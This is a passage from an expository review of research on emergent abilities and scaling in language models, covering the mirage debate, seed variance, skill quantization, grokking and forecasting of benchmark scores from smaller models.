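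The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench results used those two metrics. If most did, most jumps would appear there whatever the cause. As a more direct check, the team rescored LaMDA on tasks where its multiple-choice grade had jumped, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth.

Some jumps could also be luck. Schaeffer and his coauthors count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, so a few combinations might show a jump by chance. (They put the total at around a million, but those figures multiply to 88,000.)

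In their third test, the team deliberately created jumps in image networks, where researchers hadn't reported any. One set of networks compressed photographs and then reconstructed them, with an average error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team counted only reconstructions whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Other networks, which classified handwritten characters, produced a similar jump when the team gave credit only for getting several images in a row right. These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. The team says it isn't claiming that large language models cannot have emergent abilities.

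### Is the change sharp?

The most direct replies to the mirage argument are about whether a change is sharp. Whether anyone could have predicted the change and whether it matters are separate questions.

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether their metrics produced the apparent jumps. They found that LaMDA's loss on six emergent BIG-bench tasks improved even among models whose scores were still at chance, which fits the mirage explanation well. But on three of the tasks, which required the model to write an answer, the loss curve also bent at about the scale where the scores began to rise sharply, and that bend is harder to attribute to scoring.

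They also tried metrics that give partial credit for written answers, including BLEU and ROUGE, and still saw emergence on the three tasks where these made sense. This is less convincing than it sounds, because a metric that gives partial credit can still distort the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated BLEU and ROUGE and found that a small rise in the error rate per token can make either score fall sharply.

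Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, have stronger evidence, because they trained their own models and tested them repeatedly during training, about every 43 billion tokens, on 12 datasets. The models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and learned from the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The team compared them by training loss instead of size.

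On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were exam questions and maths word problems, with one dataset of each in English and one in Chinese. The threshold was about the same for all three model sizes, so the team proposed defining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

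To check whether scoring explained the threshold, they rescored the exam questions by the probability the model gave to the right option, and the threshold remained. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). A model that always gives four options 25% each scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. One that always gives the first option 100% averages 1.5, because it scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest. Neither score requires any knowledge of the answers. An improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 can therefore mean that a model has stopped being overconfident, and only a score below 0.75 shows that it does better than guessing.

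Du and colleagues apply this to the LaMDA results and conclude that only the largest model did better than chance, so the smooth Brier curves had obscured a threshold. The objection is good in principle, but their figures depend on a guess about how the mirage paper scaled its scores.

Their results also have gaps. They used continuous metrics only on the exam questions, so exact-match scoring may still explain part of the threshold on the word problems. Scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends there rather than making the leap that people often associate with sudden abilities. Loss values also depend on the training text and how a model divides it into tokens, so other developers can't look for the same 2.2 threshold in their own models.

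*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in how models recall sequences from earlier in the prompt. Models of different sizes acquired one recall ability at a loss of about 0.065 and another at slightly more than 0.1, although the larger models reached those losses after fewer training examples.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) describes a retrieval task that small enough models can't do at all. The model has to follow a chain of statements, such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", which has three steps. Nearly all large language models are transformers, in which each layer lets every position in the text copy information from other positions, a process called attention. Muşat assumes that one position can copy from another only if they already share some information, and that it then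 copies everything there. Under these assumptions, each layer can at most triple the number of tokens whose information a position holds, so a chain of D steps requires at least log₃(2D) layers. This minimum is 1.9 for four steps, so two layers might be enough, but it rises to 2.1 for five steps, so a two-layer model must fail however many weights each layer has.

Muşat calls this a "very strong counterargument" to the mirage claim. It shows that an ability can be truly absent below some size. But it can't explain the thresholds in real language models, because the required number of layers is too low. The smallest model in the loss experiments, with 300 million weights, has 12 layers, which the formula says is enough for chains of more than 265,000 steps. Muşat expects models to need more layers in practice than the formula gives, and in his experiments with one to eight layers, the later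 steps of a chain required deeper models.

His training results may be more relevant to real models. When the training target contained only the end of the chain, none of the 64 models learned to follow even three steps, whatever their depth. They could learn longer chains when the target also included the intermediate steps. In another experiment, a 24-layer model learned slowly for 450 passes through the data, then abruptly acquired a mechanism for the first step and soon built on it for the second. The measure of error was continuous, so scoring can't explain the sudden change. However, this change occurred during one model's training, so it isn't a difference between models of different sizes.

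There is less evidence from larger models. Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, describe the debate as ongoing. An S-shaped curve fit their results better than a power law on problems that require combining facts from different places, while the power law fit better on simple look-up. They had only four models, with 15 trials of each type per model, and added one data point from earlier literature. They estimate a threshold of about 50 billion weights but call it highly speculative.

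### Could anyone have predicted it?

If loss per token improves smoothly, measuring it in small models can reveal progress before exact-match scores rise. This gives some warning but doesn't necessarily show when the scores will rise. Wei and colleagues say they couldn't predict this from their own loss curves.

The missing step may be fairly easy for an arithmetic task. If p rises along a known curve and the p^L approximation holds, one can calculate how large a model must be to get half its sums right. The step is harder for multiple-choice questions, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A larger model may give both the right answer and a wrong one higher probability, which leaves its choice unchanged. In the multiple-choice tasks that Wei's team examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers diverged at about the scale where the scores improved.

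The Word in Context test shows how a reasonable guess that more scale won't help can be wrong. With one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion weights. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. PaLM then beat chance at 540 billion weights without that change.

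A known threshold in loss could make forecasting easier. In the invented scaling law used earlier, L(N) = 2 + 100/N^0.25, a model reaches a loss of 2.2 at 62.5 billion weights, where N^0.25 = 500. A developer who knew that some ability starts at that loss could plan for it. But someone has to train a model past the threshold to learn where it is. Du and colleagues also did 28 smaller training runs, with up to 6 billion weights and 500 billion tokens, and all of them scored close to chance on the four datasets with a threshold, so those scores would not have suggested that the exam results were about to improve.

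In the retrieval task, by contrast, anyone who accepts its assumptions can work out the minimum number of layers before training. An ability can therefore appear suddenly and still be predictable. A gradual ability can also be hard to predict if nobody thought to test for it, as Bommasani and colleagues feared. The usual graphs mostly show only one training run per model size, even though two runs of the same size can differ by chance. Researchers have since developed forecasting methods that use many smaller models.

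### Does it matter?

People who use a model for arithmetic need the whole answer to be right. If the correct total on an invoice is £4,812, then £9,812 and £4,813 are equally wrong by edit distance, because each has one incorrect digit. For these users, a rise in exact-match accuracy from 3% to 59% changes what they can do with the model, even if accuracy per digit only rose from 50% to 90%. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on what people want, and say they know of no study of whether human judgments have thresholds.

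Exact match is the right metric for deciding whether to rely on a model, but a poor one for watching an ability develop. The difference matters most for dangerous abilities, which Schaeffer and colleagues mention as a reason people worry about emergence. If a harmful task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that manages each step 80% of the time will complete the task in about 1% of attempts, and one that manages each step 95% of the time will complete it in 36%. Developers who test only for complete success would see almost no sign of the ability until quite late. Scoring the steps separately would give them an earlier warning.

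Any particular size threshold now matters less in practice, because developers have learned to get the same ability from smaller models. *Modular Arithmetic* reports accuracies between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition for three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, none of them fine-tuned for arithmetic. On Steele and Katz's multi-step problems, a single LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion weights solved 33%, while the older LLaMA-2, with 13 billion, solved 7%.

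Research on emergence now also covers questions other than model size. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites one paper on whether emergent abilities are just in-context learning and another on whether they survive quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely.

How much a model writes before it answers can now matter more than a large difference in size. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested several of that year's leading models on calculations where the first 15 significant digits all had to be right. This is a severe form of exact match, since 90% accuracy per digit would give a score of only 21% if errors were independent. GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right on its minimal reasoning setting and 97.8% on its maximal one. A graph of accuracy against model size would not show this jump,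 because it came from changing a setting on one model.

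## Models of one size that differ only in their random seed

Some of the jumps on graphs of emergent abilities could be luck, because a run's random seed decides its starting weights and the order in which the model reads its data. To measure how much the seed matters, researchers have to train the same model many times with different seeds, which is practical mainly for small models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues did this with up to 250 seeds per model size in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that solved the task and one that failed it, and the share that solved it usually grew with size.

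### Two groups of runs

Suppose that the runs which solve a task score 95% and the rest score 5%:

| Model size | Share of runs that solve the task | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 14% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% |
| Large | 90% | 86% |

The mean score rises steadily with model size, though hardly any model scores near 50%. A researcher who trains only one model at each of the three sizes has an 81% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 95% instead. That jump is as likely to fall between small and medium as between medium and large.

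For its main test, the team trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 runs at each model size. The models wrote their answers backwards and had markers to help line up the digits, which earlier work had found useful for sums longer than any in training. Every run of the smallest models failed. A group of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers when the team varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when it varied width. Attention heads are the separate channels through which a layer's attention works.

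Beyond that point, the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs, even where the most common score jumped. This ability therefore seems to require a real minimum model size, but plotting only one run per size could easily make that minimum look larger than it is.

The share of successful runs doesn't always grow with model size. In another task, the models had to count from one number to another, over longer stretches than in training. As four-layer models got wider, their mean accuracy fell and then recovered, because successful runs became rarer and then more common. The successful runs kept improving with width.

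Exact-match scoring can create jumps, so Zhao and colleagues also scored each sum by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a measure that changes continuously. The two groups still appeared. Because this measure depends only on the worst token, a single bad prediction affects it more than it would affect an average over the whole answer.

The results for language models are harder to interpret. The team lacked the resources to train a large one dozens of times, so it took a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, reset its final layers to random values and trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU exam questions, 80 times per mixture. With 5% exam questions, most runs scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or more. With more than 20%, every run scored around 25% or better.

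Chance on this test is 25%, so the split mainly reflects whether a model answers with a valid letter, and to a lesser extent its knowledge of the subjects. Runs of a model with 1.5 billion weights didn't split on the 10% mixture, but they also used five passes through the data instead of two, so size may not be the only reason.

Across the 80 runs, loss on the exam questions fell into separate clusters, while overall training loss formed a single smooth one. Training loss alone therefore showed almost no difference between models that could answer multiple-choice questions and those that couldn't.

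A further experiment tested whether models learn an English grammar rule or a shortcut. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, an English speaker moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, giving "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model using the shortcut moves the first auxiliary instead, giving "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules. On sentences where the two rules give different results, models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, and few reached 100%. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some had learned the shortcut thoroughly and scored 0%. The larger models applied whichever rule they had learned more consistently, so one with an unlucky seed did worse than a typical small model.

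### Similar scores, different answers

Most differences between seeds are less dramatic. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 models to the open Pythia family, bringing it to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run covered about 300 billion tokens. Average accuracy was largely consistent between runs of the same size. The only two outliers were runs with 410 million weights, and both had spikes in loss during training.

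The individual answers agreed much less. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, they agree by chance on 25% of questions, and a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. Two runs with nearly the same score can therefore disagree on more than a third of the questions. Some of this disagreement probably comes from guessing, since models this small don't know many of the answers.

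### Sudden gains and where a model looks

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used ten Pythia runs at each of the same five sizes to find out when particular abilities appear during training and what changes inside the model. They tested four abilities:

- copying: given a string and then the same string without its last token, supply that token;
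- in-context repetition: complete "atten-" with "tion" after seeing the two together earlier in the text;
- pattern completion: predict the next number in a numbered list;
- indirect object identification: name Mary as the recipient in a sentence where John gives her something.

Each test was a single prompt, and a model passed if it gave the correct token the highest probability. On the copying test, all ten runs at both 160 million and 410 million weights passed by the end of training, while some of the smaller models never did. The runs learned to copy at widely different times, with larger models learning earlier on average. Indirect object identification was harder, and most runs at around 124 million weights didn't learn it.

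Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. For most of training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the run, so it is fair to call the rise abrupt, though more frequent checkpoints might show a steep slope rather than a jump.

The jumps coincided with changes in attention. For each token, an attention head calculates how much weight to give every earlier token, and the pattern is sparse if only a few earlier tokens get much weight. Before the jump in copying, two of the relevant heads spread their weight roughly evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied.

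To test whether these attention patterns caused the gain, the team ran the prompt through the checkpoint just after the jump, recorded each head's pattern, and imposed those patterns on the checkpoint just before the jump without changing its weights. They ranked the heads by how much imposing each one's pattern raised the probability of the right token. Imposing the patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the gain. The earlier checkpoint evidently had much of what it needed but lacked the right attention patterns.

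The team chose the heads and measured their effect on the same prompt, which weakens the test. To see whether the same heads matter more generally, the team repeated the ranking with different copying prompts in seven of the runs with 410 million weights. The resulting sets of heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for heads picked at random. The overlap in individual runs ranged from 7%, barely above chance, to 46%. In most runs, different copying prompts seem to rely partly on a shared mechanism spread over many heads. Prompts of the same type also became solvable at different times, so a score averaged over many of them would rise more smoothly than the score on any one.

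Experiments with artificial data suggest that the hard part is learning which inputs to attend to. In one, each output bit depended on whether three particular input bits out of 16 contained an odd number of ones. A small transformer learned the output bits one at a time, each with a sudden drop in loss. When Baherwani and colleagues biased its attention toward the relevant bits, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. In another experiment, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps, but when its attention was biased in a similar way, it started to improve after about 100.

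In the 16-bit task, the hardest patterns used about half the bits and very sparse ones were fairly easy, so the paper's emphasis on sparsity needs some qualification. Longer inputs caused difficulty more consistently.

All the language models in the study have fewer than a billion weights, and the abilities tested are elementary. The team leaves open whether the results apply to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. It attributes the differences between runs to starting weights, but the ten Pythia runs at each size also differ in data order, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

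### How separate skills could produce a smooth total

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, by Eric Michaud and colleagues, proposes that total loss can fall smoothly even if abilities arrive in jumps, because the loss averages over many all-or-nothing skills. The theory assumes that the chance a piece of text requires the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^−(a+1), where a is a positive constant.

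Suppose also that every skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. Once a network has learned the first n skills, its remaining avoidable loss is proportional to the total frequency of the skills it lacks. Replacing that sum with an integral gives:

loss above the floor ∝ ∫ k^−(a+1) dk, from n to infinity = n^−a / a

With a = 1, the frequencies are in the ratio 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The skills a network lacks come up 5.8% of the time if it has learned the first 10, and 3.0% if it has learned the first 20. Doubling the number of skills therefore roughly halves the avoidable loss, even though the network learns each skill all at once.

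If every skill takes up the same number of weights, n grows in proportion to model size, so loss falls with size at the same exponent, a. The exponent for data is smaller, a/(a+1), if a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn each skill, because rare skills then require much more text. With a = 0.4, loss should fall with exponent 0.4 in model size and 0.29 in data.

Michaud's team checked this on an artificial dataset with 500 odd-or-even subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks that were larger or trained for longer solved more subtasks, roughly from most to least frequent. The loss on individual subtasks dropped sharply, while the average loss fell as a power law. The results for model size were noisier than those for data, and the team suspected that the starting weights influenced which subtasks a network learned.

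This shows that the mechanism can work on data built to suit it. For ordinary text, the team measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. Some tokens became predictable at one model size, but most improved at several. The team suggests that the tokens that improved at several sizes depend on several skills, each learned at a different size. This explanation may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can reproduce any gradual curve. The team concedes that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise between seeds, since it had only one run per size.

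The team also tried to find the skills themselves. It grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly training on each would change the weights of the smallest Pythia model. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08 from the loss curve. The team estimated that its measurement could be off by at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but doesn't strongly support it.

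Later work has supported parts of the theory. Baherwani and colleagues used the numbered-list test from this list of groups and found that individual models learn the skill abruptly. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from a more basic model of data, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts the exponent for model size but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the theory to motivate a scaling law that combines model size with the amount of unique data. Such a law can be useful even if the skills aren't all-or-nothing.

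The evidence is strongest against the assumption that skills are independent. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them in models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. A combination might be to write the "-ing" form of a verb in capitals. Models learned most combinations only after learning the components. Different models also learned skills in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would be an identical order). Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic and complex reasoning came late. The timing of a skill can evidently depend on chance even though the order stays much the same.

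That agreement held when Liu and colleagues counted a skill as learned at a fixed accuracy, but not when they used a fraction of each model's own best score. They also scored by exact match and sampled checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart, so their results are weak evidence on whether any skill arrived suddenly.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, revise the theory to allow for prerequisites. In their version, the time a network needs to learn a skill is proportional to the skill's difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by how often the skill is useful. For instance, raising a number to the eighth power is hard to learn from scratch but easier for a network that can already square numbers. In an artificial test with 64 subtasks, the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a single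 subtask typically did.

Minniti and colleagues haven't tested this on natural language, and say it's unclear how far it applies to complex skills, which may develop gradually. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) found that models trained on a single task went through the same stages with every seed. Copying appeared suddenly, but some of the abilities that build on it developed more gradually.

### How gradual change can produce a sudden jump

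Conversely, a sudden jump in a score can hide a gradual change inside the network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. They trained it repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

The model soon got every training sum right but did badly on new ones, as if it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

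The team worked out how the finished network does the sum. It treats each number as a rotation. On a 113-hour clock, one hour is about 3.2 degrees, so 100 hours is 318.6 degrees and 20 hours is 63.7. Together they make 382.3 degrees, which is one full turn plus 22.3 degrees, or 7 hours. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c))

where a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle for one hour. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

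With an angle of 3.2 degrees, however, the answer 8 would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer, 7. The network solves this by using five faster rotations and adding up their scores. On the fastest, one hour is about 166 degrees, so 8 scores −0.97. The answer 9 still scores fairly high (0.88) on that rotation, but only 7 scores the maximum on all five.

Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 each deal almost entirely with one of the five rotations. Removing any of the five from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. These results are strong evidence that the team found the real mechanism.

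Nanda and colleagues could then go back through the saved checkpoints and measure how far the mechanism had developed. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five rotations. Excluded loss is its loss on the training sums when the output keeps everything except those rotations, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory. These measures divide training into three phases:

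| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums and barely uses the five rotations | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation mechanism forms gradually | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Jumps to nearly 100% |

The mechanism was largely in place before accuracy jumped. The team credits weight decay, which steadily shrinks the network's weights during training. Rotation needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never learned to generalise.

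Later experiments support this account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes work that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a more efficient general one. That theory correctly predicted two new effects. A network can lose its ability to generalise when it trains further on too little data, and it can generalise late but only partly.

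The measures depend on the five rotations in the finished network, so nobody could have used them to forecast the jump during the original run. The team says it has no general way to predict when such a jump will come. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) offers measures that reveal hidden progress without knowledge of the task, but they reveal less about what the network is learning.

It is also unclear how relevant grokking is to language models. The clock network trained on the same set of fewer than 4,000 sums up to 40,000 times, while the Pythia models trained on their text about once. The sudden gains in the Pythia study were improvements on the training objective itself, without a long delay between memorising and generalising.

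### Why small models may not settle the question

The claim that smooth aggregate metrics hide changes and differences in model behavior is well supported for small models. Two models can have nearly equal training losses but opposite results on a task, or nearly equal benchmark scores but different answers to many questions. The stronger claim that the hidden changes are mostly sudden is well supported only for artificial tasks and a few elementary language skills. On ordinary text, predictions of most tokens improve at several model sizes rather than at just one.

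If the share of training runs that produce an ability rises gradually with model size, developers might be able to forecast the chance that a larger model will have it, even if they can't predict whether a particular run will. But they would need many runs to estimate that share reliably. If the true share is 50%, ten runs will produce three or fewer successes, or seven or more, about a third of the time.

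Large models may depend less on their random seed. Every Pythia run with at least 160 million weights learned to copy, and a model a thousand times larger may be just as reliable at most of the tasks people give it. Complex skills may also improve more smoothly than simple ones, because they combine many parts that a model learns at different times. But there may always be some harder skill that a large model is only just big enough to learn, as copying was for the smaller Pythias, and the seed could still determine whether the model learns it.

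Testing this would mean training a large model repeatedly, which few have attempted. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one set of ten training runs for a model with 7 billion weights, but its checkpoints aren't public. Developers of the largest models generally have a single full run to study, and they can't tell from one run whether an ability was bound to appear at that size.

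## Predicting a large model's scores before it is trained

Developers who can afford only one full-size training run have good reason to forecast its results from smaller runs. A forecast also directly tests the claim that large models are unpredictable, especially if someone records the predicted score before training ends.

### GPT-4's forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts of this kind. The first was of the model's final loss. Shortly after the main run began, OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models that had used 10,000 times less computation:

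L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the amount of computation in training, c is the floor, and b is negative, so loss falls as C grows. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, which wasn't in the training data. The report describes the forecast as highly accurate and plots it beside the result, but doesn't give the size of the error. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed GPT-4's size or training computation, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

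The second forecast covered part of a coding test called HumanEval, in which a model writes Python functions. OpenAI based the forecast on models trained with 1,000 times less computation than GPT-4 and registered it before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the results for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close. The forecasts for the other five groups were almost as close, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

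OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, not the average pass rate that people usually quote. A model that solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10% has an average pass rate of 50%, but its average logarithm is the same as that of a model that solves each problem in 30% of attempts. GPT-4's average pass rate on the full test was 67%, and OpenAI doesn't report a forecast of that number.

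The report also includes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolation would have failed. The model must say whether a bet was worth taking. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, the worked examples in the prompt contain only good bets that won and bad bets that lost, and the test question breaks this pattern. For example, someone loses a bet that had a 90% chance of winning £10 and a 10% chance of losing £20. The bet was worth £7 on average, so the right answer is yes, but a model that relies on the outcome will answer no. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models' scores would have underestimated its performance.

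### Why loss is easier to forecast than a score

Much of the difference comes from multiple-choice scoring, which also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. In this invented example with four options, the larger model gives the right answer ten times more probability in both cases, but the likeliest wrong answer decides whether it gets the question right:

| Model | Right answer | Likeliest wrong answer | Other two together | Right answer's share of the total | Result |
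|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 50% | Correct |
| Larger, case 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 46% | Correct |
| Larger, case 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 40% | Wrong |

Rylan Schaeffer, the first author of the mirage paper, later studied this problem with Schoelkopf and other colleagues in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely the result tracked training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of questions. That fell to 40% of questions when they used the right answer's share of the total probability across all the options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened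 the correlations further.

The Brier score, which the mirage paper had used to make jumps disappear, didn't make scores predictable again, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Fluctuations in these probabilities don't cancel out over a large test, because the effect of moving probability from one wrong answer to another depends on whether either was nearly as probable as the right one.

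It may be possible to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers too, since they tend to rise with computation along with that of the right answer. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the team leaves the problem to later work. This explanation covers only multiple-choice tests. For written answers, the p^L argument gives a different reason why scores are harder to extrapolate than loss.

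*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores changed direction, jumped, fell as models improved, or were too noisy to show a clear trend.

That 39% depends heavily on experimental details. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one project's models but followed a clean trend in another's. The two projects gave the models different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one project's results seemed to have no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and his coauthors conclude that developers have to check for a trend in their own setting before relying on it, not that the other 28 tasks are unpredictable in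 principle.

### Fine-tuning small models to find a threshold

Du and colleagues found that some scores stay at chance until loss falls below a threshold, but they could find the threshold only by training a model past it. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to estimate it earlier. Fine-tuning models on a task makes their scores start to rise at a higher loss, so weaker models show the ability. More fine-tuning examples raise the threshold further.

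The team describes the score as a flat line followed by a slope:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

B is the score at chance, L is the model's loss before fine-tuning, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. They fine-tune small models on different numbers of examples, D, and fit a curve for how the threshold moves:

E = k × (log D)^a + c

Finally, they set D to the few worked examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should start to show the ability without fine-tuning.

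They tested this on checkpoints from the OpenLLaMA family, using a model with 3 billion weights to make the forecasts and models with 7 and 13 billion to check them. The tests were MMLU, GSM8K (school maths word problems), CommonsenseQA and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). All four forecasts of the loss threshold were within 0.1 of the true value.

They also left out the more advanced checkpoints to measure how early the method could predict an ability. On MMLU, it worked with checkpoints trained using 4.3 times less computation than the earliest model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. One forecast in the GSM8K series failed between two that succeeded, probably because of noise.

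A error of 0.1 in predicted loss can mean a large error in model size. The team also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult coding test on which the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that scores would start to rise once loss fell about 0.15 below that model's. They estimated that this would take roughly 325 billion weights, more than four times as many, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this against.

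Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that further training would have produced anyway, or it might bring out an ability the model already has. They suspect the method will work less well for systems that have to combine many skills. The method also requires fine-tuning examples, so someone has to anticipate the ability, which doesn't always happen, as in-context learning shows.

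### Forecasting accuracy directly from computation

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dispute the view that task scores are unreliable to forecast. Their formula goes straight from computation to accuracy:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy after a correction for guessing, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. (OpenAI used nearly the same formula for HumanEval, but took the logarithm for each problem separately.) Suppose that each tenfold increase in computation halves −log Q. Halving the logarithm takes the square root of Q, so accuracy rises from 1% to 10%, then to 32%, 56% and 75%. The gains are largest in the middle, even though −log Q halves at every step.

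The Apple team trained models with up to 17 billion weights on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and forecast scores on 12 benchmarks for runs with up to 6.7 times more computation. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K. Forecasting a proxy for loss and then converting it into accuracy gave errors about three times as large as those from the direct formula.

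The formula needs above-chance scores, so the team fitted it only to runs that did at least 5 points better than guessing. A second set of models, trained only on web text, did no better than guessing on maths and code. The results show that scores are predictable once an ability has begun to appear, for one training recipe and one mixture of data.

### How far very small models can go

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, worked with much smaller models and forecast only loss. They fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on one with 268 million. The smallest model trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

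Earlier researchers had found scaling laws unreliable at this size. Lourie and his coauthors blame poor choices of hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training, such as how fast the weights change. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no scaling law. With 64, one became visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings. The share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million weights to 28.1% at 134 million.

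Even the well-tuned scaling law was reliable only near the sizes measured. When it was fitted to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed over those sizes but diverged beyond them, because each sample gave a different estimate of the floor.

They had the same problem when they compared two versions of the transformer that place a step called normalisation at different points. If they assumed a separate floor for each version, the fitted curves suggested that the older one would eventually do better, but if they assumed a shared floor, the newer one stayed ahead. They chose the newer version partly because it did better over the range they had tested and partly because it was easier to tune.

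### Forecasts from models that score almost zero

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tackle the case that the Apple formula leaves out, where the small models hardly ever succeed. They make the test easier by degrees until small models score above zero, then work back to the original test. They give hints in three ways:

- truncation, which shows the model the first part of a worked solution;
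- masking, which shows the whole solution with some of its words hidden;
- logit mixing, which lets a stronger "teacher" model influence each token of the answer.

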